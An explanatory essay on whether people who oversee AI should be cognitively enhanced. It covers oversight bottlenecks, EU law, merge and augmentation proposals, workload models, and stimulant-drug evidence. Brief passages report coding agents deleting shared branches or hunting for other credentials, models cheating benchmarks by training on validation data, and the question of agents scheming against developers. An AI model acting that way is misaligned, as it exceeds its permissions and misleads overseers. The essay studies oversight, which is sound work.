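# Should the people who oversee AI be cognitively enhanced, and who should get the enhancement?

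## What limits a human overseer of AI

A human overseer of AI checks what an AI system does and corrects, stops or reports the system when it goes wrong. Cognitive enhancement is any intervention that raises a healthy person's mental capacity or performance. It may be biomedical, meaning that it acts on the body, as a stimulant, brain implant or genetic change does, or it may be a software tool that does part of the thinking. AI systems now produce more work than people can read, much of it too difficult for most people to follow, and some researchers have proposed enhancing overseers. Whether that would help depends on what limits an overseer.

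### One overseer's job

Many software developers oversee AI when they use coding agents, which are AI systems that write software and run commands on a computer by themselves. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, can prompt its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. The user reads a line or two of text and clicks to approve or refuse.

The dangerous requests often look like ordinary work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's log of incidents. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program's code), and the agent issued a command that would delete branches on the shared server. In another, an agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials.

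To stop the deletion, the user has to notice that the command reaches the shared server and not just their own machine. They also have to understand that the deletion may be irreversible and that the request may have meant only local copies, and then refuse before the command runs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight similarly. The overseer needs the right information, must detect the relevant cues and interpret them correctly, and must be capable of intervening when an intervention is feasible. Greater mental capacity mainly helps with detecting and interpreting. Even a brilliant reviewer will miss the problem if the screen does not show which server a command will reach.

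People oversee AI badly, at least under test. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each coding session, one permission prompt was changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was making the case for its own product, which replaces most human approvals with that check. The testers also had no code of their own at risk, so engineers guarding a live system might well do better. Still, users show a similar pattern in ordinary use, approving 97% of permission prompts. They reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, which suggests that they can be critical when the question seems worth reading.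 Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

### What EU law asks for

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, turns this job into a legal requirement for "high-risk" systems. Providers must design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the European Commission's *Article 14* text, consolidated to 27 July 2026, the overseer must be able to:

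- understand the system's capacities and limits and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret that output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- interrupt the system through a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 puts a matching duty on the organisations that use the systems. *Beyond Automation*, a paper on medical responsibility, notes that these organisations must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

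None of this sets a standard of mental capacity. Where the legislators wanted a stronger check, they required a second person. No one may act on a match from remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features, until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. A broad exception removes this requirement in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum wherever EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

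As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and extended the deadlines, according to the law firm Cooley. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, including biometric identification, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU rules already regulate. Most systems already on the market by those dates fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly. Existing systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change, according to the amended text in *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

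### Five bottlenecks, and which of them enhancement could widen

In *AI alignment is a human problem* (2026), Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, identify five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI: biased and context-sensitive judgement, contested values, limited attention and throughput, limited counterfactual reasoning, and verification limited by the overseer's expertise. Enhancement would affect some of these much more than others.

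Cognitive enhancement has the clearest chance of helping with attention and throughput (the amount of AI output a person can review in a given time). Someone who understands code faster can review more of it, and someone who stays alert longer should miss less. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for the point at which agents act faster than their overseers can follow, and warns that this can happen unnoticed, long before any particular failure.

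People get worse at detecting rare events when they watch for them over a long period, an effect called the vigilance decrement. The psychologist Norman Mackworth showed it in the laboratory in 1948 (Klein and Feltmate, 2025, *The vigilance decrement*). One study cited in *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* found that detection fell by 15% in 30 minutes of a monotonous task. AI auditors are likely to face the same conditions. According to UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda, they must catch rare failures in a stream of data that is nearly all fine.

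*Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026) calls the vigilance decrement one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, but its cause is still disputed, which matters for enhancement. Watchers may lose sensitivity, so that they are less able to tell a target from a harmless event. Or they may shift their criterion and want more evidence before they raise the alarm. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) notes that either change lowers the detection rate, so the rate alone cannot show which has happened. According to work reviewed in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, much of the decrement may be a shift in criterion that comes from motivation and effort. If so, sharper perception would do little to help a reviewer who notices an odd command but approves it because the last fifty were harmless. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's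 figures fits both explanations, because the published figures count the dangerous commands that testers stopped but not the safe ones they refused.

Overseers also choose to be inattentive some of the time. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people who work with AI agents said they check less when the stakes are low or time is short. "When I am rushing, I am more mindless," one of them said. An overseer who could think faster may take on more work under the same deadline. Changing the job, for example by rotating people between tasks as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests, addresses the problem more directly.

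An overseer can be wide awake and still be biased. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, notes, for example, that an irrelevant extra option shifts people's preferences and an initial number skews their estimates. The same distortions get into the human feedback that developers use to train AI systems. The most important bias for an overseer is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when available evidence shows that it is wrong. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on hiring software, uses a definition from earlier research that includes both omission errors, in which a person fails to notice a problem because the machine did not detect it, and commission errors, in which the person follows the machine's bad advice.

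A mammogram study gives an idea of how far ability protects people against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. On those 12, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced readers' from 82.3% to 45.5%. Experience is not the same as mental capacity, but it is a fair guide to what a more capable reader might gain. The loss was about 37 percentage points for very experienced readers, compared with about 60 for inexperienced ones, but the very experienced readers still got more than half of these cases wrong.

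Counterfactual reasoning means working out what would have happened otherwise. An overseer might ask whether a narrower command would have done the job, or whether the agent would have behaved the same way if it had no sign that anyone was watching. Such questions quickly lead to many possibilities, and a person can keep only a few in mind, so a larger working memory should help. But often the overseer is missing a fact that reasoning can't supply. In that case, running the doubtful command on a disposable copy of the system will usually settle the matter faster than thinking harder.

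Verification becomes expertise-limited when the overseer does not know enough to tell good work from bad. UK AISI gives the example of judges who cannot tell whether code will run just from reading it. Greater cognitive capacity might let people learn a field faster, but they would still have to learn it and stay in practice as AI does more of the work. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that they would otherwise lose their skills. Even experts cannot always settle a question. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers how much one experiment reveals about whether an AI agent is scheming, or secretly working against its developers' intentions. Researchers can break such a question into smaller ones, but experts are likely to keep disagreeing about some of them.

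Enhancement has least to offer where values are contested. Voudouris and colleagues observe that values vary between individuals and cultures and change over time. Two people overseeing a system that screens job applicants may agree on its error rates for every group and still disagree about whether those rates are fair enough to keep it running. Some disputes about values rest on mistakes of fact or logic, and clearer thinking might narrow those. The rest are about whose priorities should count, and a cleverer overseer has no better claim to settle them than anyone else.

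### A simple model of errors caught

A rough formula helps in comparing an enhanced overseer with other remedies:

share of errors caught = share of output reviewed × chance of spotting an error when reviewed × chance of acting in time

The figures below are illustrative, and they assume that the overseer samples the output at random.

| Case | Share reviewed | Chance of spotting | Chance of acting in time | Errors caught |
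|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 0.6 | 0.9 | 5.4% |
| Detection better by a fifth | 10% | 0.72 | 0.9 | 6.5% |
| Share reviewed doubled | 20% | 0.6 | 0.9 | 10.8% |
| AI output doubled, same overseer | 5% | 0.6 | 0.9 | 2.7% |

Improving any one factor by a fifth has the same effect, so reading a fifth faster helps as much as spotting a fifth more errors. But some factors have more room for improvement than others. A reviewer who spots every error in what they read, but reads only a tenth of the output, catches 9% of all errors, while an ordinary reviewer, or a team of them, who reads everything catches 54%.

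Random sampling is the assumption that matters most. If a filter first picks out the most suspicious tenth, and that tenth holds half of the errors, the same overseer catches 27%. If the reviewed tenth holds less than a tenth of the errors, the figure drops below 5.4%. The factors also affect one another. Doubling the share reviewed gains nothing if the extra load halves the chance of spotting an error from 0.6 to 0.3, and detection among Anthropic's testers fell by more than half over a long session. The formula also leaves out false alarms, so an overseer who refused everything would have perfect detection despite being useless.

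The chance of spotting an error varies greatly with the set-up. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge safety-relevant items one at a time, without AI help, and took the most common answer among three. These groups of three were right on 62.5% of all items, and on 89.7% of the detailed robot task plans that were unsafe. Anthropic's testers, interrupted during other work, caught 13.6%. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but a gain of a fifth looks small next to a gap that wide.

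Studies of enhancement usually report an effect size instead (SMD, for standardised mean difference), which is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of individual scores. With an effect size of 0.2 and scores that follow a bell curve, the average enhanced person does better than about 58% of unenhanced people. Using an effect size in the formula requires knowing how widely overseers differ. If they spot 60% of errors on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an effect size of 0.2 raises detection to 62% and the share of errors caught from 5.4% to about 5.6%. This assumes that the whole gain carries over from the laboratory test to the job. The improvement of a fifth in the table would require an effect size of 1.2.

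The amount of AI output to check also keeps growing. When output doubles and the overseer's pace stays the same, the share of errors caught falls to 2.7%, and the same one-fifth improvement raises it only to 3.2%.

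## The proposals, and whether enhanced humans could keep pace

Proposals to enhance humans because of AI have different aims. Some proponents hope that people can merge with AI systems, or at least communicate with them fast enough to stay in charge. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), want AI companies to stop so that much smarter researchers have time to work out how to build AI safely. A more modest proposal is to make existing overseers somewhat better at the checking they already do. An objection that defeats one of these proposals may not apply to the others.

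### Earlier ideas about augmentation

In his 1960 essay "Man-Computer Symbiosis", the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed a partnership in which people would set the goals and judge the results while computers did the routine work. He had kept a log of his working hours and found that about 85% of his thinking time went on preparing to think, such as by looking things up or plotting graphs. He thought machines would eventually outdo the human brain at most things, and that the partnership would last until then, which might be 10 years or 500.

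The engineer Douglas Engelbart took a broader view in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962). He treated a person's language, tools, methods and training as parts of one system, so improving any of them could make the person more capable. To show how much tools matter, he had people write with a pencil tied to a brick, which slowed them badly. In his view, a clearer review screen enhances an overseer just as a drug might.

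In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed embryo selection and other biological routes to greater intelligence alongside AI. One reply in an online discussion, *Why not to solve alignment by making superintelligent humans*, cites Bostrom for what it describes as the general view that augmentation is relatively safe, so it would be good to have it before advanced AI, but also relatively difficult, so it will probably not come first.

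### Merging with AI

Elon Musk argues that brain implants would help people communicate with AI faster. In an August 2024 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, he estimated that a person puts out less than one bit of information per second, averaged over a whole day, while an AI might communicate at trillions of bits per second. For the AI, dealing with a human would be "like talking to a tree". Musk worried that such slow communication would make it hard to align AI with what people collectively want. He thought implants from his company Neuralink might raise human output by a factor of a thousand, perhaps a million or more. He estimated that this was 10 to 15 years away and said he would not call it a panacea.

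Musk has kept to that aim. In April 2026, he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that Neuralink's goal was "AI safety" through "AI-human symbiosis", according to Roytburg (2026) in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*. Others in the industry are also interested in enhancement. Olson (2026) reports in *Boosting Your Brain With a Chip Carries a Price* that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's work on superintelligence, wants to put off having children until an implant like Neuralink's can augment their intelligence.

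For an overseer, though, output is rarely the problem, since refusing a dangerous command takes only one bit. The testers in Anthropic's experiment who approved such commands could easily have refused, but they didn't notice that they should. Having to fit a thought into a few words also forces people to pick out what matters, and Musk himself expected them to become more verbose with a higher data rate. A thousandfold increase in output would therefore produce a smaller increase in guidance.

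In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, argued instead for merging with AI to avoid conflict. He assumed that superhuman AI will arrive unless humanity destroys itself first. He reasoned that two species that both want to be dominant will fight, so it is better for them to become one team. He called a merge "probably our best-case scenario". He defined a merge loosely, and thought it might involve electrodes in the brain or just everyone becoming close friends with a chatbot.

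Altman is now a co-founder of Merge Labs, which is trying to build a brain-computer interface (a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals to it, or both). The company has raised $252 million from OpenAI and other investors, according to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*. It hopes to read brain activity using ultrasound and proteins that strengthen the signal from neurons. Most of this technology is not yet ready even for a medical device, and another co-founder, Alex Blania, expects the work to take many years.

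OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) anticipates that the interface itself will use AI software to interpret a person's intent from "limited and noisy signals". An overseer with such a device would rely on one AI to pass on their objections to another. Altman's version of merging raises a deeper problem. Overseers are useful partly because they make different mistakes from the AI, and they would lose some of that independence if they thought with the help of the system they were checking. A complete merge might serve Altman's aim of avoiding a conflict between species, but it would leave no separate overseer to check the AI.

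Yudkowsky and Soares think that trying to keep up is doomed. *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, a page on their book's website, begins with "No." They compare augmented humans with cyborg horses built with 1908 technology, in the year Ford introduced the Model T. They say a cyborg horse as fast as a racing car may be possible in principle, but nobody would have built one before racing cars existed, or even at around the same time, even with a head start of two to twenty years.

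They also doubt that a faster connection would do much. Screens already get information into the brain quickly, and the hard part is turning it into understanding or skill. An implant that did this would have to fit in with a person's existing thoughts and beliefs, and scientists are far from knowing how the brain encodes those. If scientists began to learn this, AI researchers might use the partial discoveries before anyone had a working implant. Even if a person could control ten computers by thought, an AI could control a million and work ten thousand times faster.

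Overseeing AI is not exactly a race, so the horse comparison, though persuasive about races, does not fully apply. A railway signaller can stop a train without outrunning it, but needs to see the danger in time and have few enough trains to watch.

### Smarter researchers during a halt

Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless write that "humanity should be augmenting humans", though for a different purpose. They want augmented people to help solve the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI system reliably pursue the goals people intend. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, another page on their site, argues that the problem is solvable, but that today's researchers cannot reliably tell a real solution from one that merely feels convincing. Alchemists were in the same position when they thought they had learned to make gold. Scientists usually recover from such mistakes when their ideas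 fail in practice, but the first serious mistake with a superintelligence might kill everyone.

Many AI researchers would like AI to do this work. Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI able to solve a problem that the best human scientists can't would already be dangerous, and that nobody would know how to check its answer. They would rather give the problem to people one or two steps beyond Albert Einstein or John von Neumann. Such people might catch themselves rationalising, and learn to feel sure of an idea only when it will work. Einstein worked out general relativity from slight evidence, long before satellites could confirm it, which suggests that people can sometimes get things right without failing many times first.

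The plan therefore targets verification that is limited by the overseer's expertise, where ordinary enhancement seems to offer little. It would take a large number of augmented researchers years or decades, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that it cannot run alongside AI development, so the companies would have to stop first. Yudkowsky and Soares are also unsure whether the biotechnology would work, though they think it deserves far more investment.

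Other supporters of human intelligence amplification, as they call it, openly acknowledge that the work is at an early stage. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, a 2024 survey, opens with a table of numbers that its author says are made up. *SFF's HSEE grant round*, a post about a grant round for such projects, favours genetic methods because its author thinks they are quite likely to work, but notes that they can benefit only future children.

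### Would smarter humans be safer?

Yudkowsky and Soares assume that enhanced people would mostly want what other people want. Beren (2025) argues in *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* that this assumption is the weakest part of the idea. Humans already have strong drives for power and status, and clever ones can plan betrayals and pretend to go along with their teachers. Power also tends to corrupt people over time.

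Developers can also pause an AI, retrain it, read much of its reasoning, restore an earlier version and copy the version that behaves well. None of this is possible with a person. Even setting ethics aside, a genetic experiment on personality would take around 20 years to produce a result, and every enhanced person would turn out differently. Beren concludes that anyone who cannot align an AI under such favourable conditions has no hope of aligning enhanced humans.

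Yudkowsky and Soares argue on their site that modestly smarter people would still have ordinary human brains and emotions, whereas an AI trained to sound human may be utterly unlike a human internally. They concede that it is reasonable to worry about enhanced people seizing power. As safeguards, they propose starting with visibly altruistic people, raising their intelligence slowly and putting them in a well-designed institution.

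Part of this disagreement is about scale. Beren imagines people with IQs of 300 or more and estimates that a budget of a trillion dollars, similar to spending on data centres, could produce about 10 million of them a year. Society would soon depend on their decisions. Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind a carefully chosen group, only somewhat beyond the best scientists in history. Beren's objection is much stronger against the larger programme, but it still applies to the smaller one, because a few people who design a superintelligence would hold enormous power whatever their IQ.

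The other part is about which kind of mind is easier to trust, and neither side has direct evidence on that. Beren's list of tools shows that people can inspect and correct AI systems more easily than they can other humans, but not that the tools are good enough. Enhanced researchers are easier to understand because they have human brains, but throughout history people have understood many brilliant individuals well enough and still been unable to restrain them.

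Beren also estimates that this route would take at least 40 to 50 years. That need not be a problem under a lasting halt, but otherwise the enhancement would come far too late for anyone overseeing AI now.

### Augmentation without a halt

Some people who favour augmentation do not want AI development to stop. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap*, an early 2024 newsletter essay, objects that hard limits on AI would mean policing the spread of software worldwide, by force if necessary. It argues that augmenting our brains is probably the only way to keep up with the "flood of information, invention, and complexity" that AI will bring. The essay concentrates on non-surgical devices, such as earphones that read the brain's electrical activity, and grants that a better user interface might be enough.

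The essay claims only that humans may lose their primacy if they do not try to keep pace, and its author has "no idea" whether any of these technologies will let them do so. That is a reason to do the research, but it would be a poor reason to release AI systems on the assumption that enhanced overseers will arrive in time.

tsvibt (2025), in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, makes a broader case that amplifying human intelligence would lower the risk of human extinction from AI. The post also invites counterarguments, and its author allows for being talked out of the work. One obvious counterargument is that smarter people might build dangerous AI sooner. Whether they would make it safer by more than they hastened it depends largely on what they chose to work on, which enhancement does not settle.

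### Modest gains for existing overseers

Modest enhancement could be a drug that keeps a reviewer alert for another hour or a device that helps them keep more of a program in mind. It requires neither a halt nor a new kind of human. It assumes that oversight already works to some extent, that the overseer's capacity partly limits it, and that a small improvement in that capacity would carry over to the job.

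Advocates of amplification tend to treat such gains as welcome but secondary. A LessWrong post on the subject, *FAQ*, says weak methods "would be fantastic" but warns that the hard part is finding good reason to think a method raises general intelligence at all. Anyone who has found such a reason, it argues, can probably develop the method into a strong one anyway.

Overseers have an easier target, because a reviewer who misses dangerous commands late in a session needs to be as careful at the fiftieth prompt as at the fifth, not more generally intelligent. So a method could fail the test in the LessWrong post and still be worth using, but it would have to beat the alternatives. Hiring a sixth overseer adds about as much reviewing as raising the throughput of five by 20%, and also brings a fresh perspective.

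### How much time a gain buys

A one-off gain also has to contend with a growing workload. Suppose that the amount of AI output to review doubles every *T* months, and that enhancement raises an overseer's throughput by a fraction *g*, so that a 20% gain means *g* = 0.2. After *t* months the workload has grown by a factor of 2^(*t*/*T*). The overseer is back to reviewing the same share as before the enhancement when that factor equals 1 + *g*. Solving for *t* gives the time the enhancement has bought:

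time bought = *T* × log₂(1 + *g*)

| Gain in throughput | Workload doubles every 12 months | Workload doubles every 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 20% more | 3.2 months | 0.8 months |
| Twice as much | 12 months | 3 months |
| 10 times as much | 40 months | 10 months |
| 1,000 times as much | 10 years | 2.5 years |
| 1,000,000 times as much | 20 years | 5 years |

Both doubling times are assumptions. An overseer with a 20% boost always reviews 20% more than they would have without it, but the share of AI output they review still shrinks. To hold that share steady, they would need another 20% boost every 3.2 months in the slower case and every 0.8 months (a little over three weeks) in the faster one.

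The last two rows use Musk's range for how much implants might raise human output, on the very generous assumption that reviewing would speed up just as much. If the implants arrived in 10 years, the short end of his estimate for the wait, a workload that doubled every year would have grown about a thousandfold by then, so a thousandfold gain in reviewing speed would only bring the overseer back to where they started.

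At least one measure of AI has recently grown fast enough to double every three months. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments. On eight AI research tasks, the model being tested designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI, the same in every run, wrote the code and ran the experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn then compared the computing time the model needed to reach a given score with the computing time the best human attempt needed. They recruited 24 experts for the human attempts.

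By this measure, the leading models' efficiency has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.0 months), compared with every 14 months before that. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts. But the models' final scores, regardless of how much computing time they used, doubled only every 14.6 months and did not accelerate. If the workload grew at the same rate as the final scores, a 20% gain would offset 3.8 months of growth instead of 0.8.

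Neither figure measures how much there is to review. A model that chooses experiments well needs fewer of them to reach the same result, which might leave less to check, but a laboratory would more likely use the saved computing time to run more experiments. To measure *T*, an organisation would have to count the items that need a person's judgement each month, and the count might well differ between kinds of work.

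### When the pace argument fails

The formula assumes that only AI keeps improving. If AI slows down, *T* gets longer and the same enhancement lasts longer. With a doubling time of five years, a 20% gain lasts almost 16 months, and under a complete halt it lasts indefinitely. The pace argument therefore has little force against Yudkowsky and Soares's plan, which includes a halt. Proposals to limit AI progress would also make every form of enhancement more useful.

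The argument also weakens when only a few decisions need a person, because those decisions can multiply much more slowly than AI output grows. For example, the number of mammograms depends on how many women attend screening, not on how good the software is. A coding agent may run thousands of commands for every one that could destroy a live database. If the organisation can pick out the dangerous commands, a good reviewer may keep up for years.

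To find out whether any of their models had cheated, Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI auditor check every run, then confirmed the flagged submissions by hand. This kept the human workload small, but a person who sees only flagged submissions will not find cheating the auditor missed.

Finally, checking can be much easier than producing. Anyone can multiply two numbers to confirm that they are the factors of a third, even if a computer took months to find them. In TasteVal, a model could use up to 40 hours of computing time on a task, while scoring a submission typically took less than 10 minutes, or less than 1/240 of that limit. But easy checking, like enhancement, only delays the point at which people fall behind. If a person can check work 240 times faster than an AI produces it, they can keep up through nearly eight doublings of the AI's speed, which take about eight years at one doubling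 a year but only two at one every three months. After that, they fall behind unless a machine does the checking.

A quick check may also be incomplete. The scores in TasteVal measured how good a submission was, but not whether the model had followed the rules. The most common violation was training on data reserved for validation, and detecting it required an audit of the run.

Some of the most important work can't be checked quickly. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked experienced researchers which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Even after discussing their disagreements, and even on their most confident judgements, the researchers agreed with each other an estimated 77% of the time. The AI model Claude Fable 5 agreed with them 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

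## Stimulant drugs and brain stimulation

Stimulant pills would be the easiest first step in giving existing overseers a modest boost, because the drugs are already on the market. Researchers have mainly tested methylphenidate (best known as Ritalin), amphetamine and modafinil. Doctors prescribe the first two for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and modafinil for narcolepsy, which causes excessive daytime sleepiness. Healthy people also take all three in the hope of working better.

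### How the drugs act

Neurons signal to each other by releasing chemicals such as dopamine and noradrenaline, then take them back up through transporter proteins. Methylphenidate blocks the dopamine transporter and, more weakly, the noradrenaline one, so more of both chemicals stays between the cells. Amphetamine does the same and also makes neurons release extra dopamine. How modafinil works is less clear. *Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023) reports that it slows the removal of dopamine too, but also affects noradrenaline and changes the levels of two other signalling chemicals, glutamate and GABA.

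In *Stimulant medications affect arousal and reward, not attention networks*, Kay, Wheelock and colleagues (2025) tested the common assumption that these drugs sharpen attention directly. They used scans from a large US study of children aged 8 to 11 to see which brain regions rise and fall in activity together at rest. Of 5,795 children with complete data, 337 had taken a stimulant that morning. These children differed from the others mainly in regions that control movement and reflect how awake a person is, and also in networks that help people anticipate rewards and decide whether to persist at a task. The attention networks showed no significant difference, although the study had 95% power to detect one.

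The timing suggests that the drugs were responsible. Another 76 children had a prescription but skipped their dose that morning, and their scans showed no significant difference from those of unmedicated children. Kay and colleagues found the same main changes in a trial that repeatedly scanned five healthy adults with and without 40 mg of methylphenidate. In the children, the pattern linked to the drugs looked much like the pattern linked to longer sleep.

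Children with ADHD had better grades and test scores if they took a stimulant, and children who slept little but took one had grades as good as those of well-rested children. Well-rested children without ADHD did no better on a stimulant, except that they reacted about 100 milliseconds faster on a memory task. Children on stimulants had this faster reaction time regardless of sleep or diagnosis.

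These performance results are weaker evidence than the scans. They all come from children, and nobody assigned the children to take a drug or go without. Many of the medicated children in the group "without ADHD" also had some form of it. Under the strict definition that Kay and colleagues used, only 18% of the medicated children had ADHD, but 75% did under a broader definition that included past ADHD. So roughly 70% of the medicated children counted as not having ADHD met the broader definition. If the drug had raised their performance from below average to average, they would have looked the same as children it hadn't helped.

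Kay and colleagues conclude that stimulants make people more awake and more willing to persist at unrewarding tasks, without raising their ability. That might still help an overseer who has to review dozens of dull permission prompts, if the vigilance decrement comes largely from fading motivation.

### How much they help rested adults

Roberts, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?*, pooled 47 studies that compared a drug with a placebo in healthy adults who had slept normally. Their effect sizes are easier to picture as the chance that a random person on the drug outscores a random person on placebo. If scores follow a bell curve, then

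chance of outscoring = Φ(SMD / √2)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. The √2 is there because the gap between two people's scores varies more than a single score does. A useless drug gives 50%.

| Drug and ability | Effect size (SMD) | Chance of outscoring |
|---|---|---|
| Modafinil, overall | 0.12 | 53% |
| Modafinil, updating items held in memory | 0.28 | 58% |
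| Methylphenidate, overall | 0.21 | 56% |
| Methylphenidate, inhibitory control | 0.27 | 58% |
| Methylphenidate, sustained attention | 0.42 | 62% |
| Methylphenidate, recall | 0.43 | 62% |
| D-amphetamine | no effect found | about 50% |

Inhibitory control means holding back a response, as when an overseer stops themselves from clicking "approve" out of habit. Sustained attention is the closest match to watching for rare failures. The overseers in the earlier example review a tenth of the output and spot 60% of the errors in it, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If methylphenidate's effect on sustained attention carried over in full, they would spot 64.2%, and the share of all errors caught would rise from 5.4% to 5.8%. Modafinil's overall effect would raise that share to 5.5%.

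Other meta-analyses have generally found small gains too. *The Efficacy of Modafinil as a Cognitive Enhancer* (2019) pooled 19 trials in people who were not short of sleep and found an effect of 0.10. The effect did not differ significantly between kinds of ability, so modafinil's 0.28 for memory updating seems more likely to be a chance subgroup result than a specific benefit of the drug. Doses of 100 mg and 200 mg worked about equally well.

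*Prescription Stimulants' Effects on Healthy Inhibitory Control, Working Memory, and Episodic Memory* (2015) pooled 48 studies of methylphenidate or amphetamine, with 1,409 participants. The drugs had small effects on inhibitory control and short-term recall and medium-sized effects on delayed recall, but there were signs of publication bias, meaning that studies with disappointing results may not have been published. Methylphenidate's effect of 0.43 on recall could well be too high for the same reason.

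Individual trials are often too small to be conclusive. In *Cognitive enhancement effects of stimulants*, Repantis, Bovy and colleagues (2020) gave 48 men a placebo on one day and methylphenidate, modafinil or caffeine on another, with 16 men for each drug. Methylphenidate reduced fatigue and improved recall the next day, while modafinil had no significant effect on any measure. Only caffeine significantly improved sustained attention.

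In *Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting* (Sambeth, Toth and Blokland, 2025), 75 students studied four short texts and sat an exam on them 24 hours later. Some took 20 mg of methylphenidate before studying, some took it before the exam, and the rest took only placebo. Grades did not differ significantly, but the data don't establish the title's conclusion. Students who took the drug before the exam averaged 7.0 out of 10, against 6.4 on placebo. This gap is about 0.4 standard deviations, as large as the best effects in the table, and a trial with about 25 students per group is too small to distinguish it from chance.

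### Hard problems

Most of these studies used simple tests. Bowman and colleagues wanted a task closer in difficulty to real work, so they used the knapsack problem. Each puzzle shows 10 or 12 items with weights and values, and the solver has to pick the most valuable set within a weight limit. Taking the items with the most value per unit of weight solves only the easiest puzzles, and the others require a systematic search.

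Forty healthy people aged 18 to 35 attended four sessions at least a week apart. They took one capsule per session, in varying order, containing 30 mg of methylphenidate, 15 mg of dextroamphetamine, 200 mg of modafinil or a placebo. The trial used a crossover design, meaning each person served as their own comparison, and was double-blind, so neither participants nor experimenters knew who had taken what. The doses were at the high end of medical practice. Ninety minutes after taking the capsule, participants tried eight puzzles twice each, with up to four minutes per attempt, and they almost never ran out of time.

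Participants found the best set about half the time, and the drugs did not significantly change that. But people on the drugs tended to submit slightly less valuable sets, even though they worked harder. On methylphenidate, they spent about 29 seconds longer on each puzzle and moved items in or out about six more times. Dextroamphetamine added 19 seconds and seven moves, while modafinil's increases were smaller and not statistically significant. People on methylphenidate spent almost as long on the easiest puzzles as they did on the hardest ones without it.

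The value gained per move, which Bowman and colleagues treat as the quality of effort, fell under all three drugs. People who were above average on placebo tended to fall below average on a drug, and vice versa. The correlation between a person's standing on placebo and on the drug was −0.43 for methylphenidate, −0.55 for modafinil and −0.21 for dextroamphetamine.

Some of these results are less damning than they sound. The drop in value was small, with a coefficient of −0.003, apparently on a scale where 1 is the best possible set. Value gained per move also falls whenever someone makes extra moves and ends up with the same answer, as a careful person might while double-checking. Better evidence of worse thinking is that people's first full selection on the drugs had fewer items in common with the best one, so they seem to have started less systematically. The reversals in rank need replication,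 partly because the individual effects of methylphenidate and dextroamphetamine were negatively correlated, which is odd for two drugs that act so similarly.

Participants also took four standard cognitive tests, and neither their scores nor the drugs' effects on those scores predicted how the drugs would affect their performance on the puzzles. This is a problem for forecasting an overseer's performance from a laboratory effect size, as in the calculation above.

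*Methylphenidate, modafinil, and caffeine for cognitive enhancement in chess* (Franke, Gränsmark and colleagues, 2017) reports a controlled trial in which 39 male players competed against a computer program matched to each player's strength. Each player took methylphenidate, modafinil, caffeine and placebo on different days and played about twenty 15-minute games on each. Across all 3,059 games, none of the drugs improved results.

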